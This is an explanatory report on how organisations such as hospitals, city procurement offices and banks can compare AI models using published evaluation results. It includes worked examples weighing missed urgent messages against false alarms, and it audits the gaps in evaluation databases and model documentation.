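# Standardised, comparable evaluation reports for choosing AI models in high-stakes uses

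## Who chooses AI models, and where the test results are published

A standardised evaluation report records, in a common form, which AI model was tested, how, and with what outcome. Such reports would let organisations compare models before choosing one for work in which a mistake can damage someone's health or leave them without income. No common form is in general use yet. Developers, universities, government bodies and commercial testers publish results in different places and formats. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation Cards* that interpreting these results falls to the people least equipped to do it.

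### Three buyers

North Country Hospital in Newport, Vermont, is a small hospital nearly two hours from the nearest large referral centre. In early 2025 it was considering an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, when its physicians asked whether patients had to consent first. The ethics committee said yes and recommended a standing group for such questions. Batchelder and Dale describe how that group works in *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*. Dale co-chairs the group and Batchelder's consultancy sponsored the article, so the account is not independent. The group's members come from clinical practice, IT, operations, compliance and medical ethics. Staff who want a tool fill in a form on its expected benefit, the patient data involved, who will be accountable for it and what it will cost. The vendor gets a questionnaire about validation, bias testing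 and maintenance. The group then recommends approval, conditional approval or deferral.

The committee makes a suitability judgement, which is a decision about whether a system is good enough for one stated use. It also reviews AI features that come with upgrades to software the hospital already owns, so "buyer" is best taken to mean anyone who chooses a model for a use, whether or not they pay for it. Test scores are only part of the decision. CommonSpirit Health, which runs 150 hospitals, dropped an AI scribe vendor that could not meet its patient data requirements, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026).

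A city's procurement officer usually chooses among finished products. Five of the seven cities studied in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) could not develop AI themselves. The officer decides whether a vendor's product meets the city's needs and rules, relying largely on what the vendor discloses. Many US agencies now send vendors the AI FactSheet, a list of 23 open-ended questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues read 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Agencies wanted to use the answers to check products before buying them, but vendors often treated the form as marketing.

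A large bank's risk team validates models by checking that they are conceptually sound and comparing their outputs with what actually happened. Three US regulators revised their guidance on this work in April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, notes that the guidance extends to vendors' products. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and it excludes generative AI (models that produce text or images) and agentic AI (models that carry out tasks in many steps). It therefore covers a purchased credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that summarises loan files. An opinion piece in American Banker concluded that bankers will themselves have to sort out many of the concerns that the guidance does not address.

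In all three settings, the error affects someone who did not choose the model. A mistake in an AI-drafted note can stay in a patient's record until another doctor acts on it. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes two government failures: SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court found to violate the right to privacy, and Poland's automated profiling of unemployed people, which the Constitutional Court struck down. Both rulings came after the authorities had used the systems on real people. By the time a buyer notices a problem, it has usually signed a contract, trained its staff and connected the tool to its records.

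### What people test, and with what

A model is the trained network. People use a system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards and interface. Systems built on the same model can differ greatly. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Safeguards can also change what a tester measures. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how filters in Anthropic's own apps sent some prompts for the earlier Claude Fable 5 to be answered by a weaker model.

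An evaluation is any organised test of a model or system, and it can be informal. For example, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its September 2026 model, reports that experts probed whether the model could break into hardened web browsers. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. One benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The scoring rule depends on the task. A tool that flags scans for possible cancer needs two figures: sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, and specificity, the share of healthy scans it correctly leaves unflagged. Sensitivity alone is not enough, because a tool could score perfectly by flagging every scan.

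A high score can be useless to a given buyer. Samson and colleagues, who work largely for the City of Amsterdam, point out that a policymaker can learn little from a score of 88% on MMLU about whether a model can draft letters to citizens. For that purpose the score has little validity, which is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it.

A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and grades its answers. More than two dozen exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, and they do not all score the same way. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's interface. The gap between the higher figure and a rival's score from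 the standard harness means very little, because two scores are comparable only when the difference between them reflects the systems and not the way they were tested.

A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in many steps. OpenAI's scaffold for programming is Codex; Anthropic's is Claude Code. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the commercial testing firm ran each company's models in that company's own scaffold, so its coding scores belong to the pair and not to the model alone. (People in the field often call Codex a harness as well, which does not help.)

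First-party results come from a model's developer, and third-party results come from someone independent of the developer. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reported large gains, including a rise from 22.4% to 64.6% on a benchmark of scientific computing work. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave it 61 on a general index, the same score as its predecessor and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI included these index scores in its own table. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that a second independent tester, Vals AI, saw no major advance either. The tests differ, so these results could all be correct.

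### Where results appear

Developers publish model cards and system cards. A model card gives people thinking of building on a model its version, intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card is meant to cover the assembled product, but tairc warns in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* that companies use the label for different things. In practice, the leading labs use system cards to justify releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 begins its findings with whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, then turns to hacking. This focus suits safety researchers and regulators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some material relevant to a hospital, but the health section takes up about two of its more than seventy pages.

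Companies publish launch posts on their blogs for customers and the press. OpenAI's post for GPT-6 Astra includes tables of scores and endorsements from customers. Each score is the highest the model reached at any effort setting, which controls how much computation it uses per answer.

Researchers write papers mainly for other researchers, to introduce a benchmark or compare models on one. The papers explain their methods at length, but their results go out of date quickly. For example, Samson and colleagues tested more than 30 models for Dutch government work. The newest model in the sample of results they printed in August 2026 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier.

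Leaderboards rank many models on the same tests. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a study of medical leaderboards, says they allow quick numerical comparison within one framework but advises against choosing a model on that basis alone. Even specialists seem to follow this advice. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), seven of the eight computer scientists relied mainly on recommendations from peers, though that is a tiny sample. Amsterdam's staff, including technical staff, found leaderboards hard to navigate.

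Government institutes also test models, mainly to inform policy and safety decisions. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes its own reports; tairc cites one from November 2025 in which human testers worked through scenarios with AI applications. An institute's results can also appear in a developer's document. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra appear as sections of OpenAI's system card.

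Commercial comparison sites come closest to addressing buyers, though they mostly address software teams. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model 65, the top score, on an index of nine benchmarks. It also reports cost and time, which other places that publish test results tend to leave out. The model costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per test task, against a median of 13 minutes for comparable models. The benchmarks cover areas such as coding, physics and office automation, but none is specific to patient care or public services.

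### Following one model

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. A buyer who starts with OpenAI's post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, will read that Astra is for the hardest projects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) repeats the company's figures, in which Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. OpenAI added that Fable's leaderboard results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

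OpenAI publishes the safety findings separately in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has chapters on biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to speed up AI research. For an outside view, the buyer can read Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which reverses the order and ranks Fable 5.2 above Astra. Other scores come from other publishers, including the software company Cognition, which runs a coding benchmark, and Vals, which runs a science index.

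A buyer may already have notes on the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis scored it 61 in September but about 57 by November, because the firm had moved to a new version of its index with a different set of tests. Model names also vary between sources. Reuel and colleagues found one model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so a buyer who searches for one name can miss results under the others.

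### From model cards to shared databases

Attempts to standardise how developers document AI models go back to 2018, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google posted a paper proposing model cards. Brooks, Huang and Mace, in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, trace the idea to the growing use of models in policing, hiring, healthcare and lending. Amazon, NVIDIA, Hugging Face (the main site for sharing models) and others adopted the format. But developers fill in the cards unevenly and write them for engineers. The card for Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, describes it as "an auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". Brooks and colleagues propose a second, plain-language card for policymakers, based on a NIST template.

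*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a 2023 article in *Science* by Ryan Burnell and fifteen co-authors, argues that papers reduce a test to one or two averages, which hide where a system fails. Its main example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. The system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. An organisation serving mostly darker-skinned women would have expected errors on one face in ten but seen them on one in three.

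A reader could uncover such a gap with item-level results, which show the outcome on each test question, but researchers rarely release them. One analysis that Burnell cites found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues reported their results in full. Rerunning the tests is a poor substitute because it is increasingly expensive and companies restrict access to their best models. Burnell and colleagues therefore asked researchers to break performance down by the features of a task that might matter, and to publish item-level results wherever privacy and practicality allow. Journals and funders could require this of academics, and regulators could set policies for everyone else. Burnell concedes that researchers have had little incentive to do the extra work.

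The shared databases of 2026 carry out part of that programme. Every Eval Ever, which grew out of a workshop at a machine-learning conference in 2024, collects evaluation records. Each record contains one result and the facts needed to interpret it. The database held about 230,000 results when IBM Research described it. Evaluation Cards, a project by Reuel and colleagues, builds on those records and covers 5,816 models. Both are early versions of a single public location where records for many models appear in the same form. Neither can compel developers to contribute, and if a company withholds the settings behind a score, Every Eval Ever can only flag them as missing.

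## Stating what the use requires before looking at scores

A buyer has to define the job before using scores to judge a model. The buyer needs to know whether any model is good enough for that job, and which of the acceptable ones does the least harm when it goes wrong. Leaderboards are meant to show which model is best overall, and that model can be the wrong choice for a particular job. In an article for the World Economic Forum, Teo reports controlled tests of a system for handling supplier invoices in which the most capable and most expensive configuration performed worst.

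### Turning a use into requirements

A hospital might want a model to sort the messages patients send through its website. That description is too vague to test, because the system might move urgent messages to the top of a nurse's inbox, or it might decide by itself which messages can wait. The second job is much riskier, even if the same model does both.

The workflow can also create errors. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which models judge which of two patients needs attention sooner. The paper points out that an inbox sorted this way could keep pushing the same minor message to the bottom. Some health systems require a reply within 72 hours however small the question, so a hospital with that rule needs a system that accounts for waiting time.

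Next, the hospital has to describe who the messages come from. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, with 41 scenarios written by physicians. The real messages were simpler (US school grade 4.6, against 5.8), and 59% contained colloquialisms, against 20% of the scenarios. About 8% of the patients were under 18, so a parent or guardian wrote for them. A model that handles tidy clinical prose well may do worse on messages like these. It may also do worse for some groups of patients than others, which *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* recommends investigating before deployment. Any minimum standard should therefore apply to each large group the hospital serves as well as to the overall average.

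*Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), a study that researchers carried out with lawyers, advises hospitals to demand error measures that correspond to concrete harms before procurement. For a translation tool, that would mean counting mistakes separately by severity and giving more weight to those that could damage a patient's health, so a mistranslated dose would count more than a mistranslated greeting.

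The last requirement is a floor, the level below which the hospital will not use any model. Setting one is hard even for people who work with AI every day. For their 2026 paper *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Thirteen had trouble establishing what to measure or what counted as good, such as whether a score of 40% was good or bad. One interviewee, at a company that makes case-management software, had asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, and said "no one answers." Another interviewee's team had a more workable routine. They listed what must never happen, turned each item into a requirement and attached a test to it, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had not met.

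These interviewees were building products, but a buyer who has scores but no minimum requirement is in much the same position. A buyer who sets the minimum after seeing the scores may also be tempted to choose one that their preferred model already meets.

Some minimum requirements have nothing to do with accuracy. *Toward Sustainable AI Deployment* (2026), which proposes a selection method for companies, includes a threshold for acceptable quality alongside cost, response time, data governance, vendor risk and human oversight. A model that fails on data governance is ruled out even if it scores well.

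### A hospital chooses between two models

Suppose the hospital receives 100,000 messages a year, of which 2,000 are urgent, and is choosing between two models. (All figures in this example are invented.) Model A has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and Model B has 96% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

Sensitivity applies to the 2,000 urgent messages. Model A misses 10% of them, or 200, and Model B misses 4%, or 80. Specificity applies to the other 98,000. Model A wrongly flags 3% of those, or 2,940, and Model B wrongly flags 10%, or 9,800.

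| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages caught | 1,800 | 1,920 |
| Urgent messages missed | 200 | 80 |
| False alarms | 2,940 | 9,800 |
| Share of all messages sorted correctly | 96.9% | 90.1% |
| Total cost if a miss costs as much as 1 false alarm | 3,140 | 9,880 |
| Total cost if a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms | 22,940 | 17,800 |

Urgent messages are so rare here that accuracy mostly measures how a model handles routine ones. Model A's accuracy is almost seven points higher, but a program that never flagged anything would be more accurate than both models, at 98%, while missing every urgent message.

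A miss could harm a patient, which is far worse than a false alarm taking a few minutes of a nurse's time. If the hospital decides that one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, Model A's errors are as bad as 200 × 100 + 2,940 = 22,940 false alarms. Model B's are as bad as 80 × 100 + 9,800 = 17,800, so B is the better choice.

Moving from model A to model B prevents 120 misses and adds 6,860 false alarms, or about 57 false alarms for each miss prevented. The hospital should prefer B if it considers a miss worse than 57 false alarms, and A otherwise. An accuracy figure alone cannot settle the choice, because it doesn't measure how bad each type of error is for this hospital.

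The break-even point also depends on how common urgent messages are. If 8,000 of the 100,000 messages were urgent, which is close to the share of dangerous messages that Basu and colleagues found, Model B would prevent 480 misses and raise 6,440 extra false alarms, or only about 13 for each miss prevented. So the hospital needs a rough count of its own urgent messages before it can use either model's figures.

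It also needs to know how many alerts its staff can handle. Model A flags 13 messages a day, and more than a third of them are urgent. Model B flags 32, and about one in six is urgent. If the nurses can check only 20 a day, some of Model B's flags will wait in a queue, and the model will lose part of its advantage.

Buyers will often see accuracy first because it is the measure researchers report so frequently. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common measure for models that sort cases into two classes, with a share above 50%. The paper also shows mathematically that ranking models by accuracy assumes both kinds of error are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating a wrongful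 imprisonment as exactly as bad as a wrongful release.

Researchers at the third conference, which covers health, favoured a measure called AUC-ROC. It reflects how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, without fixing a cut-off for raising an alarm. It does not assume that missed cases and false alarms are equally serious, but it weights them according to the model's own scores rather than the hospital's view of how serious each is.

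### How much worse is a miss?

Few people can say offhand how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on judging medical tests, describes an easier question, which is how high a risk must be before you would act. Suppose a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At a 20% risk, an unnecessary biopsy is four times as likely as one that finds cancer. Since that is the lowest risk at which he would have the biopsy, he must think a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

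The hospital can put the same question to its clinicians by asking whether they would want a nurse to open a message straight away if it had a one-in-100 chance of being urgent. If they would, they consider a miss at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the hospital should choose Model B. If they would want this only when the chance was at least one in 30, the ratio is 29 and the hospital should choose Model A.

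They don't have to agree on an exact figure. If one doctor says 70 and another says 300, Model B is the better choice either way. If the answers run from 20 to 200, they fall on both sides of 57 and the group has to keep talking. Flores and colleagues formalise this for models that give probabilities by averaging a model's weighted errors over only the range of ratios that experts find plausible. Their method addresses an older complaint that the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, gives weight to trade-offs no clinician would accept.

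A hospital that picks Model A for its accuracy has already weighed missed emergencies against false alarms, since accuracy counts one of each as equally bad. Choosing by accuracy therefore doesn't satisfy people who object to any such weighing. A better objection is that a single ratio ignores differences between messages and between patients. A missed report of chest pain is worse than a missed question about side effects, and patients differ in what they would accept. The hospital can set separate ratios for a few kinds of message. Differences between patients are harder to handle, because the clinicians who choose the ratio are not the people whose messages go unread.

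The Southern California Permanente Medical Group deliberately made this trade-off in software it introduced in 2023 to label patients' messages. According to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*, the group set the software to tolerate more false alarms on serious symptoms because missing a real case is worse, and accepted lower scores on conventional measures as a result. A buyer comparing products on those measures would have rated the software lower because of a choice made for safety.

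Accuracy and sensitivity also conflicted in a test on real messages. *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening* (Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues) tested six models on 503 messages from an epilepsy clinic. Five neurologists had already judged which messages were urgent, and they agreed unanimously on 384. On those 384, the most accurate model was GPT-OSS 20B, a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers. It was right 96.9% of the time but caught only 69% of the urgent messages. GPT-5 was right 87.5% of the time and caught all of them. The published rates imply only 13 urgent messages, of which GPT-OSS 20B missed four, while GPT-5 raised 40 more false alarms. GPT-5 was therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is worse than ten false alarms.

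GPT-5 Mini, a cheaper model, also caught every urgent message in the same set and raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5. But when the researchers added the messages on which the neurologists had disagreed, and used the majority vote to decide which were urgent, GPT-5 Mini's sensitivity fell to 78% while GPT-5's was 98%. The better choice therefore depends on whether "urgent" means urgent to every specialist or to most of them, and the hospital should include its definition in its written requirements. All six models are now old, so their individual scores matter less than the finding that the definition can change which model does better.

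### Relative and absolute evidence

The invented hospital's cost calculation is relative evidence because it shows only that B beats A at a given price. To judge whether B is good enough, the hospital needs absolute evidence, which is a result measured against a standard that does not depend on the other candidates. If its clinicians decide that missing more than 50 urgent messages a year is unacceptable, they need a model with a sensitivity of at least 97.5%. Both models fail, so the hospital should buy neither.

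Published scores are much better for comparing models than for showing whether one is good enough for a particular use. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they used benchmarks for *More than Marketing?* (2024). Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used scores to compare models, but the scores ruled models out more often than they ruled them in. One interviewee called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, but a good result did not have the opposite effect. A software developer had never seen anyone use a benchmark to decide whether to launch a product.

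The researchers were mostly content to know that a method beat the previous best, since that is enough to publish. The product and policy staff wanted to know whether the better model was good enough to use. An engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. The scores don't show whether a firm should rely on these models or wait for one that reaches 95%, or whether the models are already doing well if human lawyers score 60%. Many of these interviewees built their own tests or had people try the model, because public benchmarks did not resemble what their users did.

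The study's sample was small and skewed. The researchers recruited 19 interviewees through their own contacts, referrals and social media. Sixteen were men, most developed or studied AI, and people who had decided against using benchmarks were underrepresented. One was a nurse, and nobody's listed job was procurement, so the findings show how insiders read scores but give only weak evidence of how a hospital or city would. The interviews also took place before any of the models now on sale existed.

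Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed product builders more recently, between February and May 2025, with similar results. The builders worked in fields from healthcare to municipal services. Several consulted leaderboards to narrow down their options, but none ran a broad benchmark suite to evaluate the finished product, and one described such suites as "bordering on useless" for the purpose. They relied mainly on their own informal trials, on users and on experts in the field. Like the earlier group, this one had 19 people and was not a group of buyers.

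There is less evidence about buyers. eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports a survey in which 65% of respondents preferred products from established suppliers when these were available. They cited trust, easy integration and simpler procurement, which are sensible reasons but don't show that a model can do the job.

One way to set an absolute standard is to use the performance of the organisation's current process. At the Permanente group, patients used to label the urgency of their own messages, and TechTarget reports that those labels were 44% accurate, against 81% for the software. That was a large improvement for the group, even though 81% is well below Model A's 96.9%. Replies to the most serious messages also came faster, in 5 hours instead of 22. The group had also set up a staffed message centre, so the software may not account for all of the gain.

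Another approach is to fix a pass mark before testing, as Basu and colleagues did with their 2,000 Medicaid messages. Physicians had identified 165 that described a hazard, such as a metabolic emergency or a worsening addiction. For a system working without a clinician, the researchers required both sensitivity and specificity of at least 80%. They based this on the trial of an AI system that US regulators had authorised to diagnose diabetic eye disease on its own. A standard for eye disease may not suit text messages, but none of the 13 configurations they tested met it, and neither did any combination. The best-balanced single tool reached about 59% on both measures.

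A buyer who only ranked the models would still have found a winner. Of the three general-purpose language models, GPT-5.5 caught the most hazards, but only 53 of the 165. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, right on 91% of messages, but it caught only three hazards. Newer models may do better. These three had no training on the clinic's own messages, unlike the simpler tools in the study, and they saw each message without any earlier conversation.

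The researchers also set a second pass mark, for systems whose alerts a clinician would review. It required a sensitivity of at least 80% and set no limit on false alarms. Two set-ups passed. The more sensitive one caught 94% of hazards but flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages, so clinicians would still have had to read most of them. A hospital that wants to save staff time needs to set a maximum alert rate as well as a minimum sensitivity.

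## Gathering the published results, and what is missing from them

Once a hospital has written down its requirements, it can make a table with a row for each requirement and a column for each model, and fill in published results. Many cells will stay empty, and many of the scores it finds will lack the details needed to check them. Researchers have counted these gaps in several ways, and some of their figures are easy to misread.

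### The Evaluation Cards audit

The most detailed count comes from *Evaluation Cards*, a paper that introduced a database of the same name, which collects results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. In June 2026 the database held 101,955 results from 30 organisations on 635 benchmarks. Several results can describe the same model on the same test, so the researchers grouped them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. They then checked whether each combination came with the basic settings needed to rerun the test.

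For most tests, the check required only the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and the output limit, which caps the length of its answers. Tests of agents also needed a plan and limits for the run. Even under this lenient check, 96.5% of the combinations lacked at least one setting. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and none of the agent tests had a plan or limits on record.

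A hospital is unlikely to rerun a benchmark, but the settings used in the test still matter to it. If a vendor saves money by capping answers at a shorter length than the tester did, the hospital's product may cut off a warning that the tested model would have finished. The hospital can notice this difference only if the tester published the limit.

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained 0.0%. Because both sides tested the same models on the same benchmarks, the difference can't come from the choice of models. It may come partly from how the results reached the database. Common testing software writes the settings into its logs automatically, whereas a record copied from a launch post includes only what the company chose to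 print beside the score. The 180 pairs are also a tiny part of the 49,865 in the database. The comparison suggests that a buyer will rarely find settings next to a developer's score, but it doesn't show that developers are hiding them.

For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. The project's home page, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now attributes 92% of results to third parties and 8% to developers. It is published by the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind both Evaluation Cards and Every Eval Ever. Buyers usually lack a second party's result to compare with the first, which would be useful because scores often disagree. For example, GPT-5's results on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, range from 84.7% to 98.9%.

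Popular tests are more likely to have results from more than one organisation. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, two or more organisations had reported results for 41% of the 401 models. The true share of single reports may be somewhat lower than 98.2%, because the researchers' name-matching software was right for only 77.4% of a sample of 200 benchmark names. If the software fails to match two names for the same benchmark, it can count results from two organisations as two single reports.

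The headline figure on documentation is the weakest. The researchers listed 28 facts that a reader might want about a benchmark and its results, such as the benchmark's purpose, scoring method and known limitations. The median benchmark had three of these (10.7%). But most of these facts come from cards that the project generates with software, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card, so the median benchmark was almost certainly one without. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest 11%.

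The 10.7% therefore mostly measures how many cards the project has produced so far. A benchmark with an excellent paper could still score 11%, so a buyer who sees a low figure should look for a paper before deciding that nobody documented the test. Two of the 28 fields were empty for every benchmark, so no benchmark could score above 93% (26 out of 28), and a score of 93% doesn't necessarily mean that something important is missing.

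### Why the website says 78%

The Evaluation Cards home page lists 78% of results as incomplete because of missing settings, down from 96.5% in the paper. The coalition has changed the rule for counting a result as incomplete, so the drop doesn't show that testers have started to publish more.

The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* sets out the current rule, which covers eight items, including the name and version of the harness. It covers more than the old rule but is easier to satisfy. Reporting any one of several settings for how the model picks its words, such as temperature, is now enough. The rule doesn't require temperature or output length when a harness scores the probabilities that a model gives to possible answers, since the model doesn't have to write anything. The items specific to agents apply only if the record mentions an agent's set-up. A tester who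 ran an agent but didn't mention its set-up would avoid those checks, so 78% may be too low in this respect.

The database has also grown, from 50,461 combinations to 134,652. About 1,760 passed the old rule, and about 29,600 pass the new one. If none of the older combinations had changed status, about a third of the added ones would have to pass. That is possible, but the easier rule probably explains some of the rise in the number passing, and the totals don't show how much.

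The same gaps are the most common under both rules. Output length is now missing from 77% of combinations, and any description of how the model picked its words is missing from 76%. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* still says that only about 3% of scores have complete documentation, which fits the old rule. Anyone who quotes one of these figures to a procurement board should give its date and the rule it uses.

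### Counts from the shared database, papers and companies

Evaluation Cards takes its results from the Every Eval Ever database, so counts from the two projects can't confirm each other. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe the database as it stood in May 2026, when it held results in 31 formats. They calculated how often each format supplied a given fact, then averaged across the formats.

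| Fact about the result | Average share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% |
| Source of the test | 96% |
| Sample size behind the margin of error | 30% |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Output limit | 23% |

These averages understate how much is missing, because they give a small format with careful records the same weight as a huge leaderboard without them. Weighting every record equally raises the share with a missing or unknown inference platform from 73% to 98%. The 98% figure is likely closer to what a buyer looking up a result will find. The platform matters because the same model can produce different outputs when different providers run it.

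The sample size is the easiest of these facts for a non-specialist to use. For example, GPT-5's 100% sensitivity in the epilepsy clinic study was based on only about 13 urgent messages. A model that catches just 79% of urgent messages would still catch all 13 about one time in 20. Without the number of cases, a hospital can't tell how much weight to give a score of 100%.

Academic papers have similar gaps. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) examined 55 papers, published between 2022 and 2025, on systems that pass a language model's work through several stages. It found no controls for randomness in 75% of the papers and no record of the intermediate steps in 61%. The sample is small and covers only one kind of paper, but it doesn't rely on the coalition's database.

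*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and a middle group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 36. Most of the indicators cover matters other than testing, such as training data, energy use and company policies, so the total doesn't measure how well a company reports its test results.

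The team's findings about tests are more useful. Developers usually publish results on their models' capabilities and risks, but with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Only some let third parties test a model before release. None of the 13 adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests, and a model trained on the test questions may score well from memory. In a buyer's table, the row for this overlap would be empty for every company. That doesn't help to choose between models, but it is a reason to trust all the other scores a little less. Evaluation Cards can't fill the gap either, because it has no dedicated field for overlap yet.

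Wan and colleagues also found that companies reveal especially little about who uses their models and with what effect. One of their indicators in this area covers a model's five largest government contracts. A city official who wants to ask another public body how a model has worked out may therefore struggle to find one that has used it.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the two years aren't directly comparable because the team updated its original indicators for the first time in 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes. Some of the fall is real, though. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The index is also a year old, and the leading developers have since released newer models.

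### What a missing setting means for a score

A score can be correct even if nobody published the settings behind it. A leaderboard might test every model at the same temperature and state this once on its methods page. Someone who copies only the score table into a database will create thousands of incomplete records, even though the leaderboard's comparisons are fair. Missing settings do more harm when a buyer combines scores from several sources, because the testers may have used different settings.

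Complete records can also mislead. The Evaluation Cards paper warns that developers may present a high completeness score as a sign of a good test, when it shows only that someone filled in the form. A company could document every setting of a test that was far too easy. A full record gives a buyer reason to look more closely at a result, but the test still has to suit the job.

The databases are also unrepresentative. Evaluation Cards has too many English-language benchmarks and too many of the most advanced models. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most-tested systems in Every Eval Ever. Both projects contain only what volunteers and software have collected, so developers' own documents may contain settings and results that nobody has entered. But a public agency that needs a small model to work in Dutch will probably find even less than these averages suggest.

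### Untested or undisclosed

An empty cell can mean that a property is untested, or that the result is undisclosed, meaning that somebody ran the test but did not publish the outcome. The table alone doesn't show which, so a hospital has to find out before it can respond correctly. If nobody has tested a model on messages from children, somebody has to do it, but if the developer already has the result, the hospital can ask to see it.

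In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) found such gaps when they designed a short standard summary and tried it on three models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, they listed 11 tests of ability, six of them without a stated measure, and entered "N.A" in every cell under safety tests and third-party risk assessment. For another small model, OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, they found one safety score and no third-party assessment.

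"N.A" can stand for "not available" or "not applicable", and either would make sense here. Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model, meaning it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Its developer may have seen little point in safety tests at that stage, or may have run some and not published the results. Three models are too few to show how common such blanks are, but they show that a standard form can still leave it unclear why a result is missing.

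The EvalEval Coalition never estimates a missing score, and its guide for policymakers rightly says that "absence of a result is not evidence of safety." But the guide also treats an undisclosed detail as a claim that somebody intentionally did not make. A blank in the database can't support that, because the result may be in a document that nobody has entered. The Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers* uses Claude Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model, as an example. The database had 39 results for it, including three on finance, all from third parties. A bank could conclude that the database had no finance results from Anthropic, but not that Anthropic had never run such a test.

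Blanks can also distort a comparison. Suppose the hospital finds these figures for the share of urgent messages that two models catch (the models and figures are invented):

| Messages | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 91% | 89% |
| In Spanish | 70% | no result |
| About children | 88% | 87% |
| Average of the published figures | 83% | 88% |

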